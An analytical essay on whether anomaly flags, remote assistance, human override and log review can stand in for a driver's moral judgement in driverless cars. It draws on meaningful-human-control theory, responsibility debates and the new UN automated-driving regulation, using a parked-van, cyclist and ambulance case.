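# Whether monitoring and human override can replace moral judgement in driverless cars

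## Driverless cars, the oversight around them and what moral judgement involves

A driverless car can drive itself for all or part of a trip. Its sensors feed a computer that identifies other road users, predicts where they will go, plans a path and works the steering and brakes. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) if it handles all the steering, braking and monitoring of the road while it is on. The best-known driverless cars are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

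An automated driving system (ADS) usually has some oversight. The car logs its own state and surroundings, automatic signals flag unusual events, and people can step in from the driver's seat, a remote desk or the roadside. An oversight layer is any such arrangement for recording, checking or correcting what the ADS does. A human driver checks and corrects too, but also sees that a situation matters to somebody, decides what to do about it, and has to explain the decision if it goes wrong. Whether oversight can take over that part of the driver's job depends on what each layer does, how fast it works and what the job involves.

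### Levels of automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for driving automation. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for oversight.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some events, so the person in the driver's seat is still driving. According to a chart in SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), that person "must constantly supervise these support features". Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz scheduled a Level 2 driver-assistance system for early users in some California cities in December 2026. A Level 2 system is not strictly an ADS, because the human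 does part of the work.

At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. The person may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, which is the car's signal to resume driving within a set time. In SAE International's example, emergency crews are directing traffic off a jammed motorway at an exit, so the ADS issues a takeover request and the person drives. The person must also react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

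Few people have used Level 3. Mercedes brought the first such system to the United States in late 2023 and shelved it, at least temporarily, in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW planned to drop its version that spring because the technology costs a lot and works in few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Other makers are still developing Level 3 systems, and General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen is testing Level 3 on public roads in the Chinese city of Hefei, though its permit does not allow sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

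At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within its set conditions. If it cannot continue, the ADS itself brings it to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stopped or otherwise safer state. Anyone inside is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. Robotaxis work this way. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that by December 2026 their fleets were growing on three continents, with a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip.

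Under SAE International's scale, Level 2 and Level 3 systems must switch off as soon as the user asks, but a Level 4 system may delay, so the person inside loses some power to override as automation rises. The levels describe who is supposed to do what, so SAE International still counts someone as the driver if they neglect to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control. Human supervision is therefore a design assumption, and experiments are needed to show whether people actually supervise.

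### Three layers and their timescales

The fastest layer of oversight is the anomaly flag, a signal that software raises when an input, situation or action departs from what engineers expected or permitted. This typically takes milliseconds to seconds. A flag may slow the car, trigger a takeover request, contact remote staff or only mark data for later review.

An override is any human act that changes what the ADS would otherwise have done. It takes seconds to minutes, because a person has to see the situation, understand it and respond. A Level 3 user may get "at least a few seconds" to prepare, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second, or about 140 metres during a ten-second handover. Instructions from the roadside, such as a police officer's loudspeaker announcement that drivers should ignore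 a stop sign, have no effect unless the ADS picks them up.

Review of the event log comes last, days to months after the event. The car writes the log as it drives, but the log leads to corrections only after an engineer, an investigator or an authority reads it and acts. This stage also includes in-service monitoring, the maker's duty to track how its vehicles perform after release and to report specified events. Review comes too late to help the people in the recorded event, but unlike a single override, it can lead to a software change in every car in the fleet.

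These layers depend on one another. Staff at a remote desk usually look at a car because a flag has alerted them, and a reviewer with millions of kilometres of data will start with the stretches that software has marked. If no flag is raised, the people in the slower layers may never see what happened.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

People can help a driverless car remotely in two ways, which news reports often confuse. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or answers a question while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

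In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where human input enters the automated system. They divide the system's work into sensing, planning and acting. Input counts as assistance if it enters at the sensing or planning stage, and as driving if it goes straight to the steering and brakes. The distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment, so an operator who turned a steering wheel only to indicate that an "obstacle" was a shadow would still be assisting. Some researchers add a category of remote intervention for simpler commands, such as releasing a stopped car, ordering a safe stop or switching the system off.

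The distinction affects who makes the choice. Normally the ADS can check or reject an assistant's input, or plan again. But Shi and colleagues note that if the assistant marks an area as drivable where the car had detected an object, the system may disregard the object, and its collision avoidance may fail. They want the assistant to keep watching in such cases. An assistant whose formal role is to supply information has then, in practice, decided that the car should go.

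Remote driving and remote assistance also differ in when a human can step in. A remote driver can take over while the car is moving, given a good network connection. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025), a remote assistant can help only after the ADS has stopped the car, which may hold up traffic. The paper reports that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox chose assistance, while the Berlin firm Vay offers remote driving. Hans works for Vay, so the paper's preference for remote driving calls for some caution, though its concern about holding up traffic is still valid.

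### Moral judgement in an everyday case

Moral judgement means noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it against other reasons, and being answerable for the choice. Ordinary driving involves all three.

A driverless car might find itself behind a delivery van parked half on the pavement of a two-lane street. A solid line, which drivers may not cross, separates the lanes. A cyclist is riding between the van and the line, with barely enough room for the car to pass her. An ambulance with its siren on is behind the car, and a traffic island stops the ambulance from going round it. The car can cross the line, squeeze past the cyclist, or wait and block the ambulance.

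Detecting a van, a bicycle and an ambulance is perception, and an ADS may be very good at it. Noticing in the moral sense also means recognising that the siren makes delay more serious, that a close pass frightens a cyclist even if nothing touches her, and that the line protects people coming the other way. The driver then has to weigh these considerations, which have no fixed ranking. Crossing the line looks right when the driver has a clear view of an empty lane, but it looks reckless just before a blind bend, where waiting a few seconds for the cyclist to get through may be best. If a police officer later asks why they crossed, the driver can give a reason, and has to take the fine or the blame if the reason is a bad one.

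Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, studied a similar case. They start from meaningful human control, roughly the idea that an automated system should respond to the relevant human reasons and that people should be able to trace its conduct to someone who understands it. They showed 18 specialists a video of an automated car behind a slow cyclist. A solid double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had a meeting to reach. Only one specialist said that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist, and that specialist was the only one with a background in the law of automated vehicles. Several thought it should cross the line. They argued, among other things, that following a cyclist closely is stressful for the cyclist and that holding up traffic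 creates its own risks, so safety was a reason for crossing as well as for staying behind.

The researchers found their first participants through their own professional networks and asked what would happen next. Participants offered views about what *should* happen unprompted, so the interviews cannot be read as a poll of those views. They do show that informed people are far from treating the traffic rule as decisive. Five of the specialists described the human driver taking control and overtaking. In their accounts, the override supplies a judgement that the software lacks, but a robotaxi has no driver to supply it.

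### Why everyday cases matter more here

Much writing on the ethics of driverless cars concerns a version of the trolley problem in which a car cannot avoid a crash and must "choose" its victims. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) collects the usual complaints that such cases allow only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume perfect knowledge and hardly ever happen. Some critics conclude that driving involves little ethics. The paper replies that ethical decisions seem rare only if we count just the life-or-death ones.

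Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, uses the example of a crosswalk. Above walking pace, no car can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, so any useful speed already trades some safety for mobility. Engineers make that trade-off for every car that runs their software, whereas a human driver makes it for only one. Himmelreich describes this as "Algorithms become policy". Programming cars to copy human drivers would not solve the problem, because people yield unfairly. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones.

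Oversight also needs time, and an unavoidable crash is over before a remote operator, or even someone in the driver's seat, can do anything useful. The parked van leaves several seconds, perhaps half a minute, so a person may have time to override the car. Crashes are also easier to notice afterwards because of the impact, the damage and the reports that follow. If a car leaves a cyclist shaken but unhurt, or delays an ambulance by thirty seconds, the log may contain nothing that anyone would think to look for.

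Designers still have some reason to consider rare dilemmas. A large enough fleet will eventually encounter a few, and the software will respond in some way whether or not anyone planned for them. But the design then determines the choice, and oversight can do little except examine it afterwards.

### Replacing judgement in the software, or in the driver

Asking whether oversight can replace moral judgement can mean two things. The software question is whether engineers can leave moral weighing out of the ADS, give it fixed rules and a safe stop, and rely on flags, overrides and reviews to catch the cases the rules handle badly. The driver question is whether, once nobody is at the wheel, oversight makes up for what the driver used to contribute.

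The software question and the driver question can have different answers. In a Level 2 car, the software needs no policy on ambulances because the driver has one. Oversight makes up for what the software lacks, but only because a human driver is still in the car, so its success there is not evidence that a robotaxi can do without a human driver. Remote assistance still relies on human judgement, but the person is further away, depends on cameras and often isn't involved until the car requests help. If an ADS handled the line, the cyclist and the ambulance as well as a thoughtful driver would, the software question would matter much less, but the driver question would still matter because somebody would have to be accountable for the choice.

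The software question and the driver question also call for different comparisons. The natural comparison for the software question is a better-designed ADS. For the driver question, it is actual drivers, including those who do not stop for pedestrians in Portland. Oversight could fall well short of good judgement and still do no worse than the average motorist.

Four plain questions apply to every layer:

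1. *Does it notice what matters?* A flag that responds to unfamiliar objects may stay silent behind the parked van, where every object is familiar.
2. *Does it act in time?* Half a minute is slow for the ambulance. For a fault that recurs across a fleet, a correction after a month can still prevent harm.
3. *Does it choose well?* Stopping is the usual safe default for an ADS in doubt, and on this street stopping is what blocks the ambulance.
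4. *Can someone answer for the result?* That takes a person or an organisation that knew enough, and had enough power, to have done otherwise. An assistant who saw four seconds of video before pressing "proceed" is a doubtful candidate.

Three of these questions correspond to the parts of moral judgement. The question about time is included because a driver judges on the spot, while oversight often has to reach the car from somewhere else. A strong answer to one question does not make up for a failure on another. A flag that fires in ten milliseconds does not help the ambulance if it fires only for the van. Layers of oversight can make up for each other's gaps, with a flag responding quickly, a remote assistant making the choice and a log recording who did what, but only if each layer passes on what the next one needs.

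## Philosophical arguments for and against substitution

The best argument that oversight can stand in for a driver's moral judgement does not require the car to judge anything. People do the judging, only earlier and somewhere else. As a set of premises it runs:

1. Designers, regulators and operators can make the moral choices of driving in advance, as policies for kinds of situation.
2. People can control a car, in the sense that matters for responsibility, without acting at the moment the car moves.
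3. Oversight keeps the car's conduct in line with those policies and corrects it when it departs from them.

If the claims about advance choice, control and oversight are all true, a driverless car still carries out human moral judgements, and someone can be held accountable for them. The first two claims are mostly philosophical, but the claim about oversight is partly factual, so philosophical argument alone cannot settle it.

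### Choosing in advance

Designers of driverless cars have months to decide how a car should respond in an emergency, with crash data and colleagues who disagree with them, while a human driver must decide alone in a fraction of a second. Kauppinen notes in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that self-driving vehicles let people apply principles for distributing risk in advance, instead of only assessing "decisions made in the heat of the moment".

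Choosing a policy also differs morally from choosing an act. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) point out that an engineer who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition, which it may act on many times or never. They conclude that it can be permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person in the same situation to do.

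Their main example is medical. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will develop into one of three forms, each harmless to one patient and fatal to the other two. A drug reverses the pattern, killing the patient who would have lived and saving the other two. Once the doctors know which form has developed, giving the drug means knowingly killing one person to save two, which most people are reluctant to do. Before anyone knows which form will develop, programming a robot to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, so every patient has a reason to want it. By the same reasoning, a braking policy that lowers everyone's risk may be fair to adopt even though it will one day injure someone who would otherwise have been unhurt.

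Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, defend a similar view against a concern raised by the philosopher Patrick Lin. Suppose driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, saving 20,000 people but killing 4,000 who would have lived. Lin finds this exchange of victims troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that each person's risk at the time society makes the decision is what matters. A glued-in windscreen occasionally delays a crash victim's rescue, but having one was still in that person's interest.

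They add the condition that no identifiable group may end up at greater risk. A fleet that made passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe would violate this condition. The medical example would also no longer be persuasive, because cyclists would know beforehand that they were the ones at greater risk.

Francis and Karhu also calculate that if each car in a fleet of 100,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of facing a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of them faces it is about 0.0045%.

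### Tracking and tracing

The claim that control does not require real-time action rests mainly on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were writing about autonomous weapons, where some critics wanted a human decision before every attack. They start from a theory of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. Drugs or a phobia can break the link with reasons, and brainwashing can make the process someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines, which they treat as part of the process through which people act. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

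- **Tracking.** The system must respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This applies however many devices, models or layers of software stand between a person and the final effect.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

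Tracking depends on how a system would behave in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that gave cyclists room only on roads that resembled its training data would have the same defect, and a clean record on those roads would not reveal it.

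On a tracing account, a drunk driver who was incapable of control at the moment of the crash is still responsible for it because they chose earlier to drink and drive. Responsibility for what a driverless car does can likewise go back to a decision made in an office.

Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a person to monitor the system. The system may track the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of the operator. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is culpable for that reason. Evidence that a car is under meaningful control therefore does not establish that its decisions are good.

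Tracing requires one person to meet both of its parts, so it can fail even when different people meet each one. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control, even though nobody intends any misuse. The same could easily happen at a robotaxi company if its engineers knew what the software misses but its remote staff, who felt responsible for the cars, did not.

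### The Delft work on driving

In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues describe a Delft University of Technology project that applied both conditions to cars. They define the "system" as the vehicle together with drivers, makers, regulators and road rules. This helps the case for substitution, because a remote desk or a reporting duty is then part of the system that has to track reasons, and the software need not track them alone.

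For tracking, the researchers use a scale that orders reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour, from close ones, such as a driver's intention to turn now, to distant ones, such as a society's aim of safe traffic. The scale shows whose reasons might be involved, but the researchers leave it to society to choose which ones should count. *CARE Drive* (2026) notes that others have tried to write the relevant reasons into decision software.

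To assess tracing, an evaluator uses a table to score each person on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of moral responsibility. The highest score anyone achieves counts for each item. Working down the table, the evaluator then carries forward the lower of the current score and the one before, so a low score early on caps the final result.

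This calculation, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, can hide a split between knowledge and responsibility. Suppose an engineer scores five for understanding and one for responsibility, a remote operator scores one for understanding and five for responsibility, and the best score for each of the other items is four. The final result is four, which looks respectable, although no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. An evaluator would have to check separately for this split, which is the same one found between programmers and commanders.

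The project also held a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that buyers understood the driver-assistance features in their cars. Such a gap in responsibility is a direct failure of tracing. The group was too small to represent the whole industry, but examiners are well placed to notice the problem.

### People and cars acting together

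Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also supports substitution, but argues from the kind of agent a driverless car is. On Nyholm's account, the car pursues goals, follows rules and defers to people who can stop or change it, but it cannot discuss its reasons or take responsibility. Nyholm compares it to a small child raking leaves on a parent's instructions. The child does most of the work, but the parent sets the goal and supervises, so they are acting together. Similarly, if an adult initiated a bank robbery and a child took part, we would hold the adult responsible even if the child carried the gun.

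The responsible partner depends on who supervises the car. Nyholm identifies the person in the car if that person watches the driving and would take over, and the makers if they monitor performance and update the software to suit their own judgement of good driving. Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the car, whose preferences set its driving style, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. For a privately owned car that its maker keeps updating, these questions have different answers, and Nyholm leaves open who bears more of the responsibility. For a robotaxi, the answer to most of them is the company.

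This is a good account of where to look for responsibility, but it is weaker as evidence of control because it assumes that the supervisors would step in if they were unhappy with the car. A sleeping parent is still responsible for the child with the rake but isn't supervising. Likewise, a maker that collects logs nobody reads is still responsible for its cars but isn't using the logs to control how they behave.

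### Situations nobody foresaw

Policies cover the situations their writers thought of and others that are similar enough. Part of a driver's judgement is recognising when a case is an exception. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) accept that a driver may be right to swerve over a solid line to avoid a collision, but they doubt that cars of the foreseeable future will have the moral sensitivity to tell when breaking a rule is justified.

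Defenders of substitution can reply that designers may also have a policy for unknown situations, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a person. Designers can also keep the car away from situations it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful control if it had separate lanes. Siebert and colleagues, whose proposal Kozlovski (2025) discusses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, would give each system explicit moral limits, such as not driving onto a lawn except in an emergency.

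This reply covers many cases, but it works only if the car can detect situations it cannot handle. Stopping can also cause harm, as in the ambulance case.

Kozlovski raises the problem that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good, as when someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Better detection would not solve this, because a system could register every relevant reason and still have no answer to compute. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people in this position can create a new reason for one option by committing to it, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for software.

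If the reasons permit either option, nobody seems to have grounds to complain about an arbitrary rule on a single trip. But in a fleet, the same arbitrary choice burdens the same people every time, so it matters who makes it. Mecacci and colleagues object on democratic grounds to designers deciding for themselves which traffic laws their cars may break. Their objection supports having regulators, rather than companies, make the choice in advance.

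### Delegating a decision to harm

Even a policy with excellent results might be wrong to hand to a machine. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, examines cases in which an algorithm rather than a human decides whether to harm and whom. Such a system acts with some independence but has no duties. If a person's right not to be harmed corresponds to somebody's duty not to harm them, it is unclear who owed that duty to the machine's victim. Eggert rejects the idea that being hit by a driverless car is just bad luck, like being caught in a landslide.

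Engineers could program the car to behave as if it had duties. Eggert calls this the "moral room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who produces correct Chinese sentences from a rulebook without understanding them. Such a car may make the right decisions, but it does not understand why they matter. Eggert argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing, which is also why we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges.

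Eggert treats the loss of a morally receptive decision-maker as a reason against delegation, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Eggert thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more harm merely because somebody could answer for it. A large enough gain in safety could therefore justify driverless cars despite that loss.

Nyholm's account suggests the reply that the designers can want to do the right thing and the car carries out their decision. Eggert's argument allows for this, since it concerns systems whose choices do not simply reduce to human ones. How far the two disagree depends on the car. Nyholm's account fits when engineers intended the car to cross a line and can explain why it did, while Eggert's objection applies to learned behaviour that surprised the car's makers.

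Human override meets the objection better than later review does, because it puts a person who can care about the outcome back into the decision. A reviewer who reads the event log a month later can regret what happened and change the software, but is too late to stop the car from acting as it did.

### How cars and drivers decide in emergencies

Heather Roff (2018) argues in *The Folly of Trolleys* that dilemmas about choosing a victim misdescribe how driverless cars work. A car's information about its surroundings is always uncertain, so it assigns probabilities to possible states of the road, estimates how each available action would turn out, and picks the one with the best expected result, repeating this as new sensor data arrive. This process need not include a step that compares two people and selects one to harm.

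Engineers make a moral trade-off when they choose the numbers that determine when a driverless car brakes, long before it encounters any particular pedestrian. As a simplified example, suppose they assign a penalty of 1 to hard braking and 1,000 to hitting a pedestrian, and that braking would prevent the collision. The car then brakes hard whenever it estimates the chance of a collision at more than one in 1,000. If the engineers raise the collision penalty to 10,000, the car brakes when the chance exceeds one in 10,000, and its passengers are jolted more often.

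Roff's point therefore supports the claim that people can choose in advance, but it makes oversight harder. A reviewer may be able to tell from the log of a single trip that the car braked late, but would need to compare many trips to find out whether a cost setting was to blame. Dilemmas may still be useful at the design stage. *The New Trolley Problem* defends them as a way to work out which features of a situation matter morally, and that defence holds even if no car ever reasons through dilemmas.

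The comparison with human drivers also supports substitution. In the last second before a crash, a driver mostly reacts, so there may be little moral judgement to replace. Santoni de Sio and colleagues found in preliminary work that drivers' behaviour did not always match their own intentions, and asked why automated systems should have to meet the tracking condition if human drivers do not.

I would accept that for the final second only, one might say, but much of a driver's judgement comes before it.

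A driver who slows down beside a row of parked cars near a school makes the choice that matters before any emergency arises. On the tracing view of responsibility, a drunk driver is likewise responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Eggert adds that the failings of some human agents don't show whether we may hand moral decisions to machines. There may be little moral judgement to replace in the emergency itself, but there is a good deal in the minute before it and in cases like the parked van, where nobody is about to crash.

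### Oversight as a procedure

If judgement moves from the driver to the people overseeing the car, those people need room to exercise it. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, see a tension in how institutions bring in human oversight to add discretion, then treat it as "an encoded procedure for solving problems". They borrow the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules that people execute mechanically and rules that serve as models, which people adapt to each case. On this view, discretion includes recognising exceptions. A remote assistant who may only press "proceed" or "wait" according to a checklist cannot act on an exception, and so functions as part of the algorithm.

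Procedures do have advantages, however. Two assistants should treat the same ambulance alike, and a checklist may help a tired assistant do better. People also exercise judgement when they write the checklist. Crafa and Scantamburlo use structure themselves in their remedy, the "moral exercise", which has worksheets and timed steps. Participants read about an AI system, write down its risks, choose the one they find most serious and read it aloud while the others listen and take notes. They tried this in 2024 with a company, a group of researchers and a university class. Such pilots can show that people are willing to reflect in this way, but not that an operator will make better decisions at a remote desk.

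The exercises suit people who set policies or review logs, because they have much more time than an operator looking at a blocked street on a screen. Mecacci and colleagues note that people who work with automated systems often have incomplete information and little time, and tend to accept the system's recommendations. The researchers consider it far too loose to require only that an operator be somewhere in the chain.

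### Blame without a real chance to act

A company might meet the demand for accountability by giving the person in the car a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think such a duty can be legitimate. If automation cut accidents by 15% and attentive users cut deaths by another 15%, users would have a moral obligation to pay attention. But the duty covers only dangers a person could reasonably anticipate in time.

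Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that people could monitor the road and intervene in time in a car that drives at least as well as the average human. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. At that rate, someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would have to stay alert for almost a century before encountering one. People might also intervene when nothing was wrong and cause accidents themselves. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if users typically cannot prevent a crash, publicly blaming them for it is a form of defamation, and is worse when the state does it. Surveys can investigate whom the public blames, but that is a separate question.

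This objection shows a weakness in Nyholm's account. Nyholm accepts that the user is responsible when supervising the car, but Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin show that a maker cannot make the user responsible just by assigning that role. The person must have a realistic chance of performing it, and the same should hold for a remote operator in charge of several cars at once.

There are two ways to respond. One is to give people a real chance to intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see no problem if the car gives timely warning of the situations it cannot handle. The other is to stop tying compensation to blame. They also propose that all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, since all users impose similar risks by using the cars. That would compensate the victims, but it would not identify anyone who understood the system and could have prevented the harm, as tracing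 requires. Nyholm also doubts that a general tax would satisfy people who want to see someone punished.

### The parked van, tracked and traced

In the parked-van case, a driverless car is behind a van and a cyclist, with a solid line to its left and an ambulance behind it. Suryana and colleagues consider tracking a suitable basis for guidelines on ambiguous everyday driving, and this case is a fair test of tracking.

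Tracking settles part of the question. Its what-if test lets an evaluator change one fact at a time, such as by silencing the siren, putting a blind bend ahead, or replacing the cyclist with a rubbish bin. A car that does the same thing in every version is not responding to the relevant reasons, even if its action happens to be right in one version. Squeezing past the cyclist also looks indefensible, because its only advantages are speed and not crossing the unbroken line, and the car could keep the cyclist safe by waiting or crossing the line.

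Tracking does not settle whether to wait or to cross when the opposite lane is clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to obey all traffic rules but to follow unwritten conventions only sometimes, which suggests waiting. Mecacci and colleagues, who include Santoni de Sio, allow that breaking a rule can be desirable when it makes people safer, which suggests crossing. Both papers use the same conditions, so the difference comes from a prior view about how much weight the rule should have.

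A ranking rule proposed by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, which Kozlovski describes, does not help much either. Under this rule, a car should act on the reason closest to its behaviour unless that reason conflicts with a more distant one. This works for a passenger in a hurry, whose wish gives way to traffic law. But the ambulance's claim to a clear road is a public reason, like the ban on crossing the solid line, and the rule offers no obvious way to choose between them. A regulator could settle the conflict by permitting cars to cross for an emergency vehicle when the view is clear, but the answer would then come from the regulator rather than the theory.

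Tracing gives firmer results about people. The robotaxi's passenger is not a candidate, because they know nothing about the software and have no part in what it does. A remote assistant who saw four seconds of video probably isn't one either. An engineer who knows that the car responds poorly to sirens is a good candidate, unless they believe the remote desk is responsible for handling ambulances. The condition is met if the company can name someone who knew about the weakness, had the authority to fix it and accepted that others would hold them accountable, even if that person was asleep when the ambulance got stuck.

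But an executive could meet the tracing condition while deciding, with full knowledge, that the cars will always wait because waiting attracts fewer fines. Tracing would identify whom to question about the delay, but not whether the decision was wrong or how to divide the blame among the executive, the engineer and the assistant. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that how much responsibility each person bears is beyond the scope of the theory.

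In this case, the event log must also record the siren, because tracking requires a response to reasons that people can verify. If the log records only speed, braking and lane position, a reviewer cannot tell whether the car took the ambulance into account and waited, or never detected it.

### What argument cannot decide

Several of these disputes depend on facts. For example, whether a duty to intervene is fair depends on how well people notice trouble and how quickly they can act, both of which experiments can measure. Control itself is harder to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that the field lacks methods for directly testing whether the interaction between drivers and automation supports meaningful human control, and describes a simulator study that compares drivers' behaviour with their own sense of control.

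Whether policies set in advance are enough depends on how often cars meet situations the policies do not fit, and on how many of those situations the anomaly flags catch. Makers supervise their cars in Nyholm's sense only if staff read the logs and change the software in response. Tracing needs evidence from inside companies about who knows the system's limits and who can order a car or a fleet to stop. Crash statistics are relevant to Eggert's trade-off between less harm and less accountability. They would have to separate cyclists and pedestrians from passengers to test Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition that no group ends up at greater risk.

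Crash rates cannot show whether a driverless car should cross a solid line on a clear road to let an ambulance pass, or how much added safety would make up for giving a decision to something that cannot care about it. Legislators and regulators can decide such questions, but where they have not, the company that writes the software decides by default.

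## What regulations require to be recorded, reported and open to human control

Regulators have decided some questions that would otherwise be left to companies. Most of their rules cover what a company must document, what a car must record and how quickly a person must respond. Very few cover how a car should weigh competing concerns, such as whether to cross a solid line to avoid frightening a cyclist.

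The broadest rules come from the United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards, which adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions, which share a technical core but differ in legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it under a 1958 treaty, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which also recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation, under a 1998 treaty, is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose whether to turn into domestic law.

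The binding version is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent out a treaty notice giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected this to take about a month. The notice prints the regulation's number, 185, in square brackets, though national delegations already call it UN R185.

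### What the maker has to show

Japan's representative told the forum that Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's own procedures and arguments. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The procedures make up the safety management system, which covers the ADS from development until after its release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft template, mentions periodic internal and external audits. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities are to check the company's safety policy, its governance structure and the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety. Such an audit could reveal that the people responsible for safety lack knowledge that others have, but the auditor would have to ask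 what each person knows, because an organisation chart shows only who holds which post.

The maker presents a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk. For instance, a maker might claim that its cars overtake cyclists safely, argue that they detect cyclists early and leave enough room, and support this with simulations, track tests and road trials. The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft guidance, this driver is a general concept. Makers should explain how they apply it, and no method is presumed to be better than another.

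Sidley quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes that the template sets no numerical performance limits. A car that passes very close to a cyclist without touching her meets that requirement. A careful driver would leave more room, but the manufacturer is the first to define careful driving.

A company could also use its safety case to set out when its cars may cross a solid line, and why. An assessor could then challenge the policy before the cars were on the road. Draft European Commission guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests judging a safety case's coverage by operating environment, driving competence, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. An assessor using that list would be more likely to examine when a car crosses a solid line than whether it frightens a cyclist.

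### Reporting after release

Under in-service monitoring, makers must investigate safety-relevant events as well as report them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises draft guidance that provides reporting templates and thresholds for a "critical occurrence". Some thresholds come from existing crash recorders, which respond to the sudden change of speed in an impact. The crash-recorder rules for buses and heavier lorries contain no representative figure, so a Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would allow but not require makers to set their own.

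A weakness in the software can matter even if no single event crosses a threshold. SAE International proposed guidance that uses the frequency and severity of a performance problem to judge whether it is an unreasonable risk. Repeatedly passing cyclists too closely could qualify, but someone would have to count the close passes to show this.

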